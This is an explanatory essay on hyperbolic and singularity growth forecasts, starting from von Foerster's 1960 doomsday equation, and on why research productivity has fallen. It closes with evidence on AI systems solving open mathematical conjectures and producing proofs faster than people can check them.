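The TAP model's fit to world GDP implies an infinite number of goods by about 2035. Such forecasts are older than the TAP equation. The best known was for Friday 13 November 2026, which has now passed. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, published it in *Science* in November 1960 with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot.

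### The doomsday equation

In most animal populations, crowding slows growth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot argued that people are an exception because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population copes better with hazards and shortages. They therefore let the growth rate rise with a power of the population N:

dN/dt = a · N^(1 + 1/k), which has the solution N = K / (t* − t)^k.

If k is 1, this is the simple hyperbolic growth of the first section. They fitted the constants to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

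N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The estimates typically differed from this curve by about 7 per cent. Because k is so close to 1, each doubling takes about half the time that remains. In 1960 there were 66 years left, so the population should have doubled in 33 years, then in about 16, then in 8.

The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, but the margin of error was 5.5 years either way. The exact day was probably a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. It is harder to tell how serious he was about the rest. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, reports from von Foerster's papers that people were originally going to "choke" to death on the day, but the published version changed this to "be squeezed". Von Foerster defended the calculation in print and never wrote about human population again. Koppl and colleagues think he and his co-authors were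 sincere about the singularity despite the humour. Von Foerster and his co-authors were certainly serious about their practical proposal that people halve the birth rate to hold the population steady.

### Thirty years ahead of the curve, then far below it

The table compares the formula's values for the middle of each year with later estimates. The estimates for 1965 and 1970 are World Bank figures from FRED's *Population, Total for World* (2026), and the rest come from *World Population (2024 and historical)* (2024), whose 2024 total agrees with the UN's 8.2 billion.

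| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimate (billions) | Yearly growth in formula | Estimated yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 16% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 76.2 | 8.2 | 42% | 0.9% |

Two years after the paper, the demographer Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* that its forecast would be proved unreliable in record time, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). He was wrong about the timing. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes a retrospective essay by the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that the hyperbola did better in the 1960s and 1970s than conventional projections, which were repeatedly too low. The population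 stayed above the curve until about 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

The population's growth rate fell below the formula's around 1975. It had stayed at about 2.1 per cent a year from 1962 to 1971 and then slowed, while the formula's rate kept rising. The population itself took almost two more decades to fall below the curve because it had built up a lead of about 11 per cent. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science, in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

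The main cause was a fall in births. Women had about four children each in the mid-1970s, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, while the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives 3.31 for 1990 and 2.25 now. Contraception became easier to get, more women went to school and took paid work, and more families moved to cities. Kremer's loop between population and technology broke when parents with higher incomes began to have fewer children. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, the cut that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot called for. The population is still growing because people live longer and large generations are now of childbearing age. The UN expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion* (2024).

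### A date that moves away

Later fits put the singularity further off. In 2001, the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted curves with a finite-time singularity to world population, economic output and stock market indices, and estimated the date as 2052, give or take ten years. They knew that population growth had already peaked around 1970, and took this as a sign that the approach to the singularity had begun to round off and that the world was entering a new regime. Koppl and colleagues also mention evidence for a singularity around 2050, but warn against raising a false alarm.

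When growth slows, the date moves back. In the 1960 formula, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years remaining, so any observed growth rate implies a date. The 1970 rate implies 2017, the 2000 rate implies 2071, and the 2024 rate implies about 2138. Between 2000 and 2024, the date moved back by 67 years. Somebody who refits the curve every decade can therefore always report a future singularity, even though the population is moving away from one.

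One date for infinite output has also passed. Bellina and colleagues mention a fit to GDP per person that put it in 2005. They regard its closeness to the 2008 financial crisis as a coincidence, and rightly so, because output fell in the crisis, which is the opposite of what the fit predicted.

### Counting milestones from the Milky Way to the internet

Two other dates are still to come. They rest on lists of turning points in the history of the universe, life and civilisation. One list, which goes back to Theodore Modis and Ray Kurzweil, has 27 entries, from the first stars of the Milky Way to the internet. The other, by the physicist Alexander Panov, has 20 and starts with the origin of life. Researchers measure the gap between each milestone and the next and treat one divided by the gap as the pace of change. Bellina and colleagues give the fitted curves as

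pace = 2.054 / (2029 − t) for the first list, and pace = 1.886 / (2027 − t) for the second.

On both curves, the wait for each milestone takes up about half the time left before growth becomes infinite. If a milestone had occurred at the start of 2026, the first curve would put the next in mid-2027, another in early 2028, and infinitely many more before the end of 2029. Each would have to be as important as the origin of life or the invention of agriculture.

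The obvious weakness is that people chose the milestones. Suppose someone lists memorable events, each half as old as the one before: 1,000 years ago, then 500, then 250. Each gap is half the age of the event that opens it, so the pace is 2 divided by the age, and the curve reaches infinity on the day the list was made. Both fitted numbers are close to 2, and both curves reach infinity within a few decades of when the lists were compiled. The fits therefore cannot distinguish an acceleration in history from people remembering fewer events from the distant past.

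The dating is also shaky. Bellina and colleagues count the ages in the first list back from 2020, which puts the transistor and the discovery of DNA's structure in 1970, though they date from 1947 and 1953. The ages make much more sense counted back from 2000. When a curve is fitted to ages, a twenty-year error in the starting point moves the singularity by twenty years.

Bellina and colleagues explain the pattern with a TAP equation in which any combination of past milestones can produce a new one, an assumption they make because they admit they know of no specific mechanism. It is unclear what it would mean, for example, for the Cambrian explosion to combine with the fall of Rome. The equation reproduces the curve, but this adds little to the evidence for it.

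### Roodman's model of world output

*Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written by the economist David Roodman for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2020, is the most careful work of this kind. Earlier researchers fitted a smooth curve and treated every departure from it as error. Roodman built chance into the growth process itself, so a lucky or unlucky century affects all later growth. His model therefore gives a range of possible futures from any starting point.

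He fitted it to estimates of gross world product, the combined output of all countries, back to 10,000 BC. Each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. The fit was close, with most observations falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. Projected forward, the model predicts that an explosion is almost certain, with a median date of 2047.

Roodman does not expect infinite output, which would contradict physics. He also points out that, contrary to the model, income per person in the richest countries has grown at a fairly steady rate for two centuries. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the model's fit is a sign of instability in the human economy more than a sign that growth must keep rising. This claim is more cautious than the date suggests and better supported,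 because feedback strong enough to produce an explosion can also magnify a decline.

### Is the long-run record hyperbolic at all?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, questioned whether economic growth has been hyperbolic. Everyone agrees that the economy grows far faster today than it did in the Stone Age, but hyperbolic growth would also require the rate to have risen with the size of the economy throughout. Garfinkel argued that the record fits at least as well with a few long periods of roughly steady growth, separated by transitions such as the adoption of farming and the Industrial Revolution. On that view, a curve fitted to the whole record joins separate episodes, and the date at which it reaches infinity is not a meaningful prediction.

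Much depends on the early data, which are poor. Estimates of world population in 10,000 BC range from about one million to ten million. Output figures do not provide an independent check, because for most of history scholars calculate them by multiplying population by an income per person near subsistence.

The 1960 curve gives 95 million people for AD 1, while Koppl and colleagues start their model with 170 million. The typical error of 7 per cent therefore applies to the estimates that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot collected, and the curve would have fitted a different set less well. Growth also does not rise steadily in the estimates that Kremer used. World population more than tripled in the thousand years before AD 1, from about 50 million to 170 million, then grew by little more than half in the next thousand. Similarly, Birchenall points out that somebody in 200 BC who extended the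 trend since the start of farming would have expected the world to reach today's population by the year 1000.

Roodman's model allows for slow millennia because it includes chance, but this also makes it harder to refute. A process with random shocks and a series of steady phases can produce much the same record, and about a dozen uncertain figures from before 1500 are too few to choose between them. Garfinkel's argument does not establish that growth came in steps, but it removes most of the support for any particular date, because the date depends on the exact shape of the curve and not just on growth being faster than it used to be.

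### Why a fitted singularity is not an event

A hyperbolic growth formula must fail by its end date, and it usually fails well before. Demographers objected to the 1960 forecast because a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. The formula's doubling time drops below nine months in May 2025, about eighteen months before doomsday. Even this limit is generous, since only women give birth and each would need to have twins. The formula also fails when extended into the past, where it gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

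The end date is therefore the latest time at which the fitted formula could still hold. It can't be used to predict what will stop the growth, or when. Bellina and colleagues reject the idea that a singularity signals an approaching slowdown. Their models include no resource limits or anything else that could cause one, so they call the singularity's date "practically unrelated to any constraints or deceleration". They are equally sceptical of interpreting it as the arrival of a new era. They also warn against using their fitted values for long-range prediction, because the continuous curve and the step-by-step model diverge as the singularity approaches.

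A small margin of error does not make a predicted date reliable, because it measures only how precisely the data fix the curve, assuming the curve continues. The margin shrinks as data accumulate and the date approaches. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted their doomsday date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. (Bellina and colleagues misread these margins as each ruler's estimate of the years left until doomsday.)

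A good hyperbolic fit is still evidence that, in the period before it fails, the percentage growth rate rose with the total, which a steady exponential cannot reproduce. In 1960 it also supported a better forecast for the next twenty years than demographers had. It does not identify the cause. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot derived their curve from cooperation, and Kremer derived his from ideas. Bellina and colleagues obtain the same curve from pairs of people, on the grounds that reproduction takes two. This last reason is the weakest, because a person has children with very few of the billions of possible partners. The number of couples therefore grows in proportion to the population, which would make growth exponential.

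All three explanations assume that the growth rate rises with size, which anyone can check before the end date. By 1980 the world had about 20 per cent more people than in 1970, but its population was growing more slowly. This slowdown was enough to show that the hyperbola had failed, thirteen years before the population fell below it.

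## If combinations multiply, why are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research has become less productive in nearly every field it examined, so it takes more and more researchers to keep a technology improving at the same rate. If each new item opens up more combinations and a fixed share of them works, invention should instead get easier as technology advances, and Kauffman conjectured that it has.

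### Chips, crops, drugs and the US economy

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, so that a pay rise is not counted as extra research effort. If a thousand researchers once raised crop yields by 2 per cent a year and it now takes two thousand to do so, research productivity has halved.

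Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. The table gives their main results.

| What improved | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 7 to 11 |
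| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% | 9 to 16 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 11 to 21 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% | 20 at the faster decline |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 14 |

The steeper declines for crops are based only on research on the plants themselves, while the others also include research on protecting them. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues use total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital cannot explain. US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth in total factor productivity has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of about 41.

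The drug figures count new drugs rather than percentage improvements. For most of the period, American regulators approved about as many new drugs a year as they had in 1970, although research effort rose ninefold. According to the online appendix (2019), research productivity fell to an eleventh of its 1970 level by 2007 and then recovered to a fifth by 2014. Bloom and colleagues warn that this count treats minor drugs and breakthroughs alike. They therefore also compared the years of life saved from cancer and heart disease with the amount of medical research, and again found that research productivity declined over the period as a whole.

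Research productivity has fallen even within single products such as chips and corn, so the growing variety of goods is not the whole explanation for the decline across the economy. Growing variety could lower economy-wide research productivity by itself. If researchers spread out over more products, each product gets a smaller share of them and improves more slowly, even if improving it is as easy as ever.

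Measured against progress instead of time, research productivity has fallen much more slowly for chips than for the US economy. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity is proportional to A^(−β), where A is the level of the technology and β is about 0.2 for chips and about 3 for the US economy. Each doubling of transistor numbers therefore made the next percentage gain only about 15 per cent harder, while a doubling of the economy's productivity made it about eight times harder. Research productivity in chips still fell quickly over time because transistor numbers doubled more than twenty times in the period.

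### Is a percentage the right yardstick?

According to an OECD discussion of the debate, the central disagreement is over which measure to use. Bloom and colleagues ask whether constant effort yields a constant percentage gain, but one could instead ask whether it yields a constant absolute gain.

This reverses the result for chips. The number of transistors doubled more than twenty times, a rise of over two-million-fold, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each researcher now adds over 100,000 times as many transistors as in the early 1970s. It hardly matters for corn, because yields only roughly doubled, so switching to bushels shrinks the decline by about a factor of two. Research productivity fell by a factor of between 12 and 52 over those forty years, which leaves a sixfold decline even at the lower end.

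Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by that year's researchers, although research adds to a stock of knowledge that yields benefits over many years and gradually loses value. The delay alone has little effect on the trend. If research effort grows by 6 per cent a year and takes ten years to produce results, research productivity is understated by a factor of 1.8 every year, but it still falls at the same rate. The loss of value is a more serious problem. When pests overcome a resistant crop variety, breeders must work just to stop yields from falling, and that work counts as research input but adds nothing to measured growth.

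How to count researchers is also in doubt. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, so graduate wages would rise more slowly than the wage of a researcher of constant ability, which they are meant to track. Bloom and colleagues allow for this by adding one percentage point a year to wage growth. That slows each estimated decline in research productivity by one point, to 4.1 per cent a year for the whole economy and 5.8 per cent for chips. The blog Nintil points out that including Intel makes the chip decline much steeper, and suggests that some companies may have become worse at research. Bloom and colleagues used an estimate near the middle of their range, so this criticism bears more on how fast research productivity fell than on whether it fell.

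### More patents but less growth

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tracks the patents of all US firms over 45 years to study two steps between research and growth. It examines how many patents firms get from their research, then how closely patents correlate with growth in output per worker.

Firms get more patents per unit of research than they used to. Those whose patenting grows faster still tend to have faster productivity growth, and the difference is about as large as before. But the productivity growth that remains after allowing for patents has fallen. Fort and colleagues conclude that firms' innovative efforts contribute as much to growth as ever, and that growth has become harder to achieve for some other reason.

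The conclusion depends on whether a patent represents the same amount of invention over time. Firms can file more patents for the same work, for example to deter lawsuits, which would make research look more productive. The 2025 version of the study addresses part of this problem by finding little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patents. The results also do not directly contradict the case studies, since chipmakers still needed 18 times the effort to keep doubling transistor numbers, however many patents they obtained.

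*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, suggests one reason firms could profit from research while the economy slows. Firms' returns to research and development rose sharply, but so did technological rivalry, and innovations became obsolete sooner. A firm that replaces a rival's product gains the rival's sales as well as the value of the improvement, so its return on research can exceed society's. This resembles the models of Solé and colleagues, in which new inventions push old ones out of use. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, also places the problem after the research stage and suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

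### Inventors who move apart

A larger space of possibilities might itself make research less productive. Ganguli, Lin and colleagues argue that inventors spread out as the space expands and then learn less from one another (*Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space*, Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper, 2026).

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed for a telephone patent. The US patent office called such competing filings an interference. In the nineteenth century there were hundreds of interferences a year, up to one for every twenty patents issued, but the rate has since fallen by more than 98 per cent. Ganguli and colleagues also compared the claims in over 11 million patents from 1836 to 2023 and found that inventions have become less alike.

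The second finding depends on the method. Similarity has fallen substantially since 1900 when measured with a neural language model, but has risen by about as much when measured with a standard method based on word frequencies. Ganguli and colleagues prefer the language model because it did better at recognising interference cases, matching people's judgements of old patents and reproducing the patent office's classes. The fall in interferences supports that choice, although changes in patent law and practice can also affect the number of cases.

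In the model, inventors sit at equal distances d around a circle representing the range of possible ideas. Each sells to nearby firms, which must pay to adapt an idea to their own needs. Inventors who are further apart have larger territories and can charge more, so bigger projects become worthwhile. The size of an improvement is proportional to d, but its research cost is proportional to d². Doubling the distance therefore doubles the improvement but halves the improvement per dollar. Knowledge also spreads less easily between distant inventors, which reduces the benefit further. Inventors move apart because learning enough to reach the frontier becomes more expensive, and they can recover that cost only from a larger territory.

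After calibrating the model, Ganguli and colleagues attribute roughly 40 per cent of the long-run decline in US research productivity to spreading out. That share depends on the structure of the model, so it is much less certain than the fall in interferences. Fort and colleagues found that growth unrelated to firms' own patents fell, as it should if firms learn less from one another. But they also found more patents per unit of research, whereas the model implies that firms should get fewer inventions from a given research budget because each project is more expensive.

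### When testing is the bottleneck

In the TAP equation, trials multiply along with combinations. Suppose instead that researchers can run only T trials a year and that a constant share p of trials succeeds. If M is the number of items, then

dM/dt = p · T, and therefore M(t) = M₀ + p · T · t.

The number of possible combinations no longer affects how quickly new items arrive. With 1,000 trials a year and a hit rate of 1 per cent, people produce ten new items a year, whether they have a hundred items to combine or a million.

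The growth rate, p · T / M, falls as items accumulate. Ten new items a year is 10 per cent growth when there are 100 items, but only 1 per cent when there are 1,000. Research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, has then fallen tenfold, even though each researcher finds as many new items as before. Restoring 10 per cent growth would take ten times as many trials. Research effort can therefore rise while research productivity falls, even if the supply of untried combinations is enormous and growing.

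Martin Weitzman built a theory of economic growth around this bottleneck in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). Researchers in his model cross pairs of ideas much as plant breeders cross varieties. The chance that a cross succeeds, π, rises with the money spent on it. If the research budget is J and there are H new pairs to try, each pair receives J/H, and the number of new ideas is

H · π(J/H).

Suppose π(x) = x/(1 + x) and the budget is 100 units. A hundred pairs then yield 50 ideas, 10,000 pairs yield 99, and a million pairs yield just under 100. Adding pairs produces many more ideas when pairs are scarce, but once they are plentiful, the number of ideas depends almost entirely on the budget.

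Weitzman lets the budget grow with output, and output grow with capital and ideas. In the long run, output then grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on the share of income a society invests in capital and research. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, finds it "somewhat disappointing and puzzling" that combinations have almost no effect on the growth rate in this model.

The model explains the lack of an explosion better than it explains falling research productivity. It implies that a society grows faster if it devotes a larger share of its income to research. The American share has risen severalfold since the 1930s, but growth has not sped up.

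Assuming a constant hit rate per researcher fits better, but it still predicts too small a decline in research productivity. If productivity rises in proportion to the number of items, each doubling of that number should halve research productivity, which corresponds to a β of 1, whereas the estimate for the US economy is about 3.

### When good recipes are rare

Most combinations may also be poor. When the economist Paul Romer presented his calculations of how many combinations there are, his colleague George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of them were like chicken ice cream. Jones accounts for this possibility in a model where people can try vast numbers of combinations and still improve only slowly.

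A recipe in the model is any selection from K ingredients, so there are 2^K recipes. Each recipe's quality is drawn independently from the same distribution, and people use the best recipe found so far. The nth recipe tried has a 1 in n chance of setting a new record, because each of the first n is equally likely to be the best. After n recipes, the record therefore lies near the quality that one recipe in n exceeds. How fast the record rises with n depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly recipes become rarer as quality increases.

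In an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the share of recipes better than x is e^(−x). Setting this equal to 1/2^K gives

x = K · ln 2.

With 10 ingredients there are 1,024 recipes, and the best has a quality of about 6.9. With 20 there are 1,048,576, and the best has a quality of about 13.9. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes but adds only about 0.69 to the quality of the best one, so about a thousand times as many recipes only doubles that quality.

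With a fat tail, the record instead grows exponentially with the number of ingredients, K. In a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, the share of recipes better than x is x^(−2), so the best of 2^K recipes is about 2^(K/2). This record rises from 32 with 10 ingredients to 1,024 with 20. The next table compares five distributions. The units differ between rows, so only the growth along each row is meaningful.

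| Distribution of quality | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 40 | Progress if K grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz (very thin tail) | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.4 | linear |
| Normal | 3.1 | 4.8 | 7.0 | exponential |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 13.9 | 27.7 | exponential |
| Lognormal | 22 | 117 | 1,150 | faster than exponential |
| Pareto with exponent 2 (fat tail) | 32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | faster than exponential |

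Even with a fat tail, the record does not become infinite at a finite date, because the number of ingredients stays finite. But steady exponential growth requires a tail that is neither too thin nor too fat. The normal and exponential distributions meet this condition, but the lognormal's tail is too fat.

Jones assumes that the number of ingredients grows because the number of researchers does. In the simplest case, each researcher adds ingredients at a constant rate, and recipe quality follows an exponential distribution. If the number of researchers grows by 2 per cent a year, the number of ingredients and output per person also grow by 2 per cent a year in the long run. Research productivity falls by 2 per cent a year, because maintaining the same growth rate takes ever more researchers. The number of recipes explodes, but output per person grows at an ordinary rate because the distribution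 has a thin tail.

Jones's model and an earlier one by the economist Samuel Kortum (1997) make different predictions about how many valuable ideas appear each year. Kortum assumed that the number of trials grows exponentially and that quality has a Pareto tail. If n is the number of trials so far, a new trial has a chance of about 1 in n of setting a record, so the number of records per year equals the growth rate of n, which is constant in Kortum's model. There might be 40,000 valuable ideas a year in 1915, 1950 and 1985, for example. In Jones's model, n doubles with every ingredient, so the number of records per year is proportional to the number of ingredients added that year, which rises exponentially. Each record is then a smaller percentage improvement. Jones cites the growth in patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers as support, but firms and universities have other reasons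 to produce more of these.

The model's weakest assumption is how many recipes people evaluate. Adding a 301st ingredient means learning the quality of another 2^300 recipes, far too many to test. The assumption makes sense only if inventors can dismiss nearly all recipes without trying them. If researchers have to test recipes one by one, and the number of tests grows exponentially, an exponential distribution of recipe quality gives only linear progress.

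### When more items add little value

The TAP equation counts kinds of things, while Bloom and colleagues measure how well things work and how much the economy produces. These measures can grow at very different rates. If every recipe in Jones's model counted as a new item, going from 10 ingredients to 20 would multiply the number of items by a thousand but only double the quality of what people use.

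The value of an extra item may also shrink as items accumulate. Suppose researchers find new items at a constant rate per person, and productivity A rises as the cube root of the item count M. Doubling productivity then takes eight times as many items. Productivity's growth rate per researcher is proportional to 1/M, and therefore to A^(−3), which matches the β of about 3 for the US economy. Koppl and colleagues, by contrast, assume that doubling the number of goods doubles output from the same labour and capital.

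The cube root only restates the decline, because nobody has counted the items. The same reasoning fails for chips. A β of 0.2 would mean that doubling the number of items multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by 32. But chips improved because better designs replaced worse ones, and a count of designs does not capture that.

### Which explanation fits the evidence?

Drug approvals are the most direct test of a constant hit rate because they count new items. If each unit of research had kept the same chance of producing a drug, a ninefold increase in effort should have produced roughly nine times as many approvals a year, but the number showed little trend. Either good molecules became rarer among those that researchers tried, or each trial became more expensive, for instance because regulators demanded larger studies. Spending figures cannot distinguish between these explanations,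 but neither involves drugs becoming less valuable.

Corn yields fit a model with limited testing and a thin tail. Research effort grew roughly exponentially, while yields rose fairly steadily, by about two bushels an acre each year. An exponential distribution produces this linear progress when the number of trials, rather than the number of ingredients, grows exponentially.

Chips fit that combination poorly because transistor counts grew exponentially for four decades. If the number of trials grew only as fast as research effort, the tail would have to be extremely fat. In Kortum's model, the exponent of the Pareto tail equals β, and a β of 0.2 would make even the average quality of a recipe infinite. Jones's model can produce the same growth with a thin tail if each ingredient makes the next much easier to evaluate. A multiplying supply of combinations is therefore most plausible as a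 cause of progress in chips, though chipmakers still needed ever more researchers.

The evidence is less clear for the US economy. Fort and colleagues found that patents per unit of research rose while growth slowed, which favours a gap between the number of inventions and their economic value as the explanation. But that gap does not explain the declines within crops and drugs, which rare successes and limited testing together explain better. The evidence most clearly contradicts the assumption that every combination has a fixed chance of success. If that chance had stayed the same while combinations multiplied, researchers in all these fields should have needed less effort for each improvement.

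## Does AI speed up the search for useful combinations?

If researchers run T trials a year and a share p of them succeeds, they produce p · T new items a year, as in the last section. AI can raise T by generating or running more trials, and raise p by picking the trials most likely to succeed. It can also supply new components, such as proved theorems, for later trials to combine. New components matter little while people already have far more combinations than they can test.

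Most trials have two stages, generating a candidate and testing it, and the slower stage limits the overall speed. A laboratory that can test ten molecules a week gains nothing from a program that proposes a thousand, unless the program also indicates which ten to test.

### Prediction as a search aid

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, built a model of economic growth around the choice of trials. If A is the stock of ideas, each researcher can draw on A^φ of them, where φ (phi) lies between 0 and 1. These ideas form Z = 2^(A^φ) combinations, and each researcher makes discoveries at the rate

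β · (Z^θ − 1) / θ.

Here β sets the overall speed, and θ (theta), also between 0 and 1, determines how strongly discoveries increase with the number of combinations. At θ = 1, every combination has a fixed chance of success, as in the simplest TAP equation. As θ approaches 0, the formula approaches β · ln Z, so discoveries rise only in proportion to the number of ideas within reach. The table sets β to 1.

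| θ | 20 ideas within reach | 40 ideas within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 27.7 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 2,046 | about 2.1 million |
| 1 | about 1 million | about 1.1 trillion |

AI could raise φ by helping researchers find relevant work, and raise θ by predicting which combinations will succeed. For any θ above 0, the model's stock of ideas becomes infinite at a finite date, even if the number of researchers never grows.

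This result holds only if there is no limit on how many combinations a researcher can test. If the number of tests is fixed, better prediction can increase discoveries only until every test succeeds. If one test in a hundred succeeds today, perfect prediction would multiply discoveries by a hundred, and any further increase would have to come from more tests.

The same economists focus on the cost of testing in a later paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*. In their setup, a predictive model ranks the candidates, and researchers test them one at a time in that order. If one of 1,000 molecules works and each test costs $1 million, finding it by testing in random order takes about 500 tests on average, or $500 million. If a program narrows the list to 100 molecules that include the working one, finding it takes about 50 tests, or $50 million.

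A company that expects to earn $1 billion from the molecule would search either way, so the program saves it about 450 tests. A company that expects to earn $200 million would search only if it had the program, and would then run about 50 tests. Agrawal and colleagues likewise conclude in *Superhuman Science* (2022) that better prediction can raise or lower the demand for testing. Where it raises demand, laboratories may become a tighter bottleneck.

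### Sixty-eight open problems

Testing can take almost no effort in mathematics, because mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) used Lean to test five AI models on 68 open conjectures. Tom Adamczewski works at the research institute Epoch AI, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, runs a website about the problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom chose the conjectures from 652 open problems on the site, requiring that a solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

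Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access but could search 476,000 mathematics papers and use standard software. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures. Two older OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's Claude models settled none. At Astra's success rate, a solution costs about $10,000.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets. It settled five conjectures in all, for a total of more than $220,000. That is three more than were counted in the first run. Astra had already settled one of those three in the first run, but that solution was not counted because it cost $405, so the further attempts added only two.

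| Conjecture | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 | 6 |
| No. 126 | 4 | 4 |
| No. 1 | 4 | 2 |
| No. 548 | 3 | 1 |
| No. 571 | 3 | 1 |
| 56 others | 172 | 0 |

Unlike combinations of equal size in the TAP equation, the conjectures did not all have the same chance of success. About 7 per cent of attempts succeeded overall, and at that rate the chance of succeeding in all six attempts at a given conjecture would be less than one in six million. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that more spending leads to more results. That holds for the two conjectures that Astra settled once in three attempts, but the 172 failures suggest that repeating the search would help little with most of the others.

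The computer checked proofs automatically, so the limiting step was generating them. Part of the difficulty may have been translation, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially if Lean's library lacks results the argument needs.

The solutions also show how hard it is to separate new ideas from new combinations. Conjecture No. 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, concerns sets such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. He thought the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra used linear algebra to disprove this, showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n. Adamczewski and Bloom write that solutions to open problems often rearrange known techniques, and that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one. Scientific American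 reported a similar problem with results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. Experts said that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

### Hundreds of manuscripts and too few readers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of results, from about 4,000 problems the company had given the model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 and special cases for another 27 per cent. If OpenAI's claims are correct, the model fully solved about 6 per cent of the problems.

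The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000, excluding failed attempts. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them raises the cost per result about elevenfold, to roughly $1,000 to $11,000. This is close to Epoch's figure, though the problems and models differ.

Within a day of the release, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in one proof, and it revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that 300 of the remaining 719 (about 42 per cent) had their main result formalised in Lean. A Lean proof rules out a faulty step, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that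 nobody had yet done this for the whole release.

In mathematics, AI now produces solutions faster than people can check them. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. More formal proofs will reduce the risk of error but won't make the arguments easier to understand.

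In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of these results, but expects that mathematicians could do all sorts of things with the new ideas once they understood them. He adds that people could also leave the understanding to AI, though he would rather they did not.

Some of the results already serve as components. One manuscript concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. It claims that a certain region contains no zeros, where mathematicians had previously ruled them out only in a thin, narrowing slice of that region. Four other manuscripts in the release cite it, according to Leech and colleagues, who also mention a follow-up from outside the release. Another manuscript claims that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether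 it has a solution in fractions. Its proof depends on two other results from the release that nobody has confirmed.

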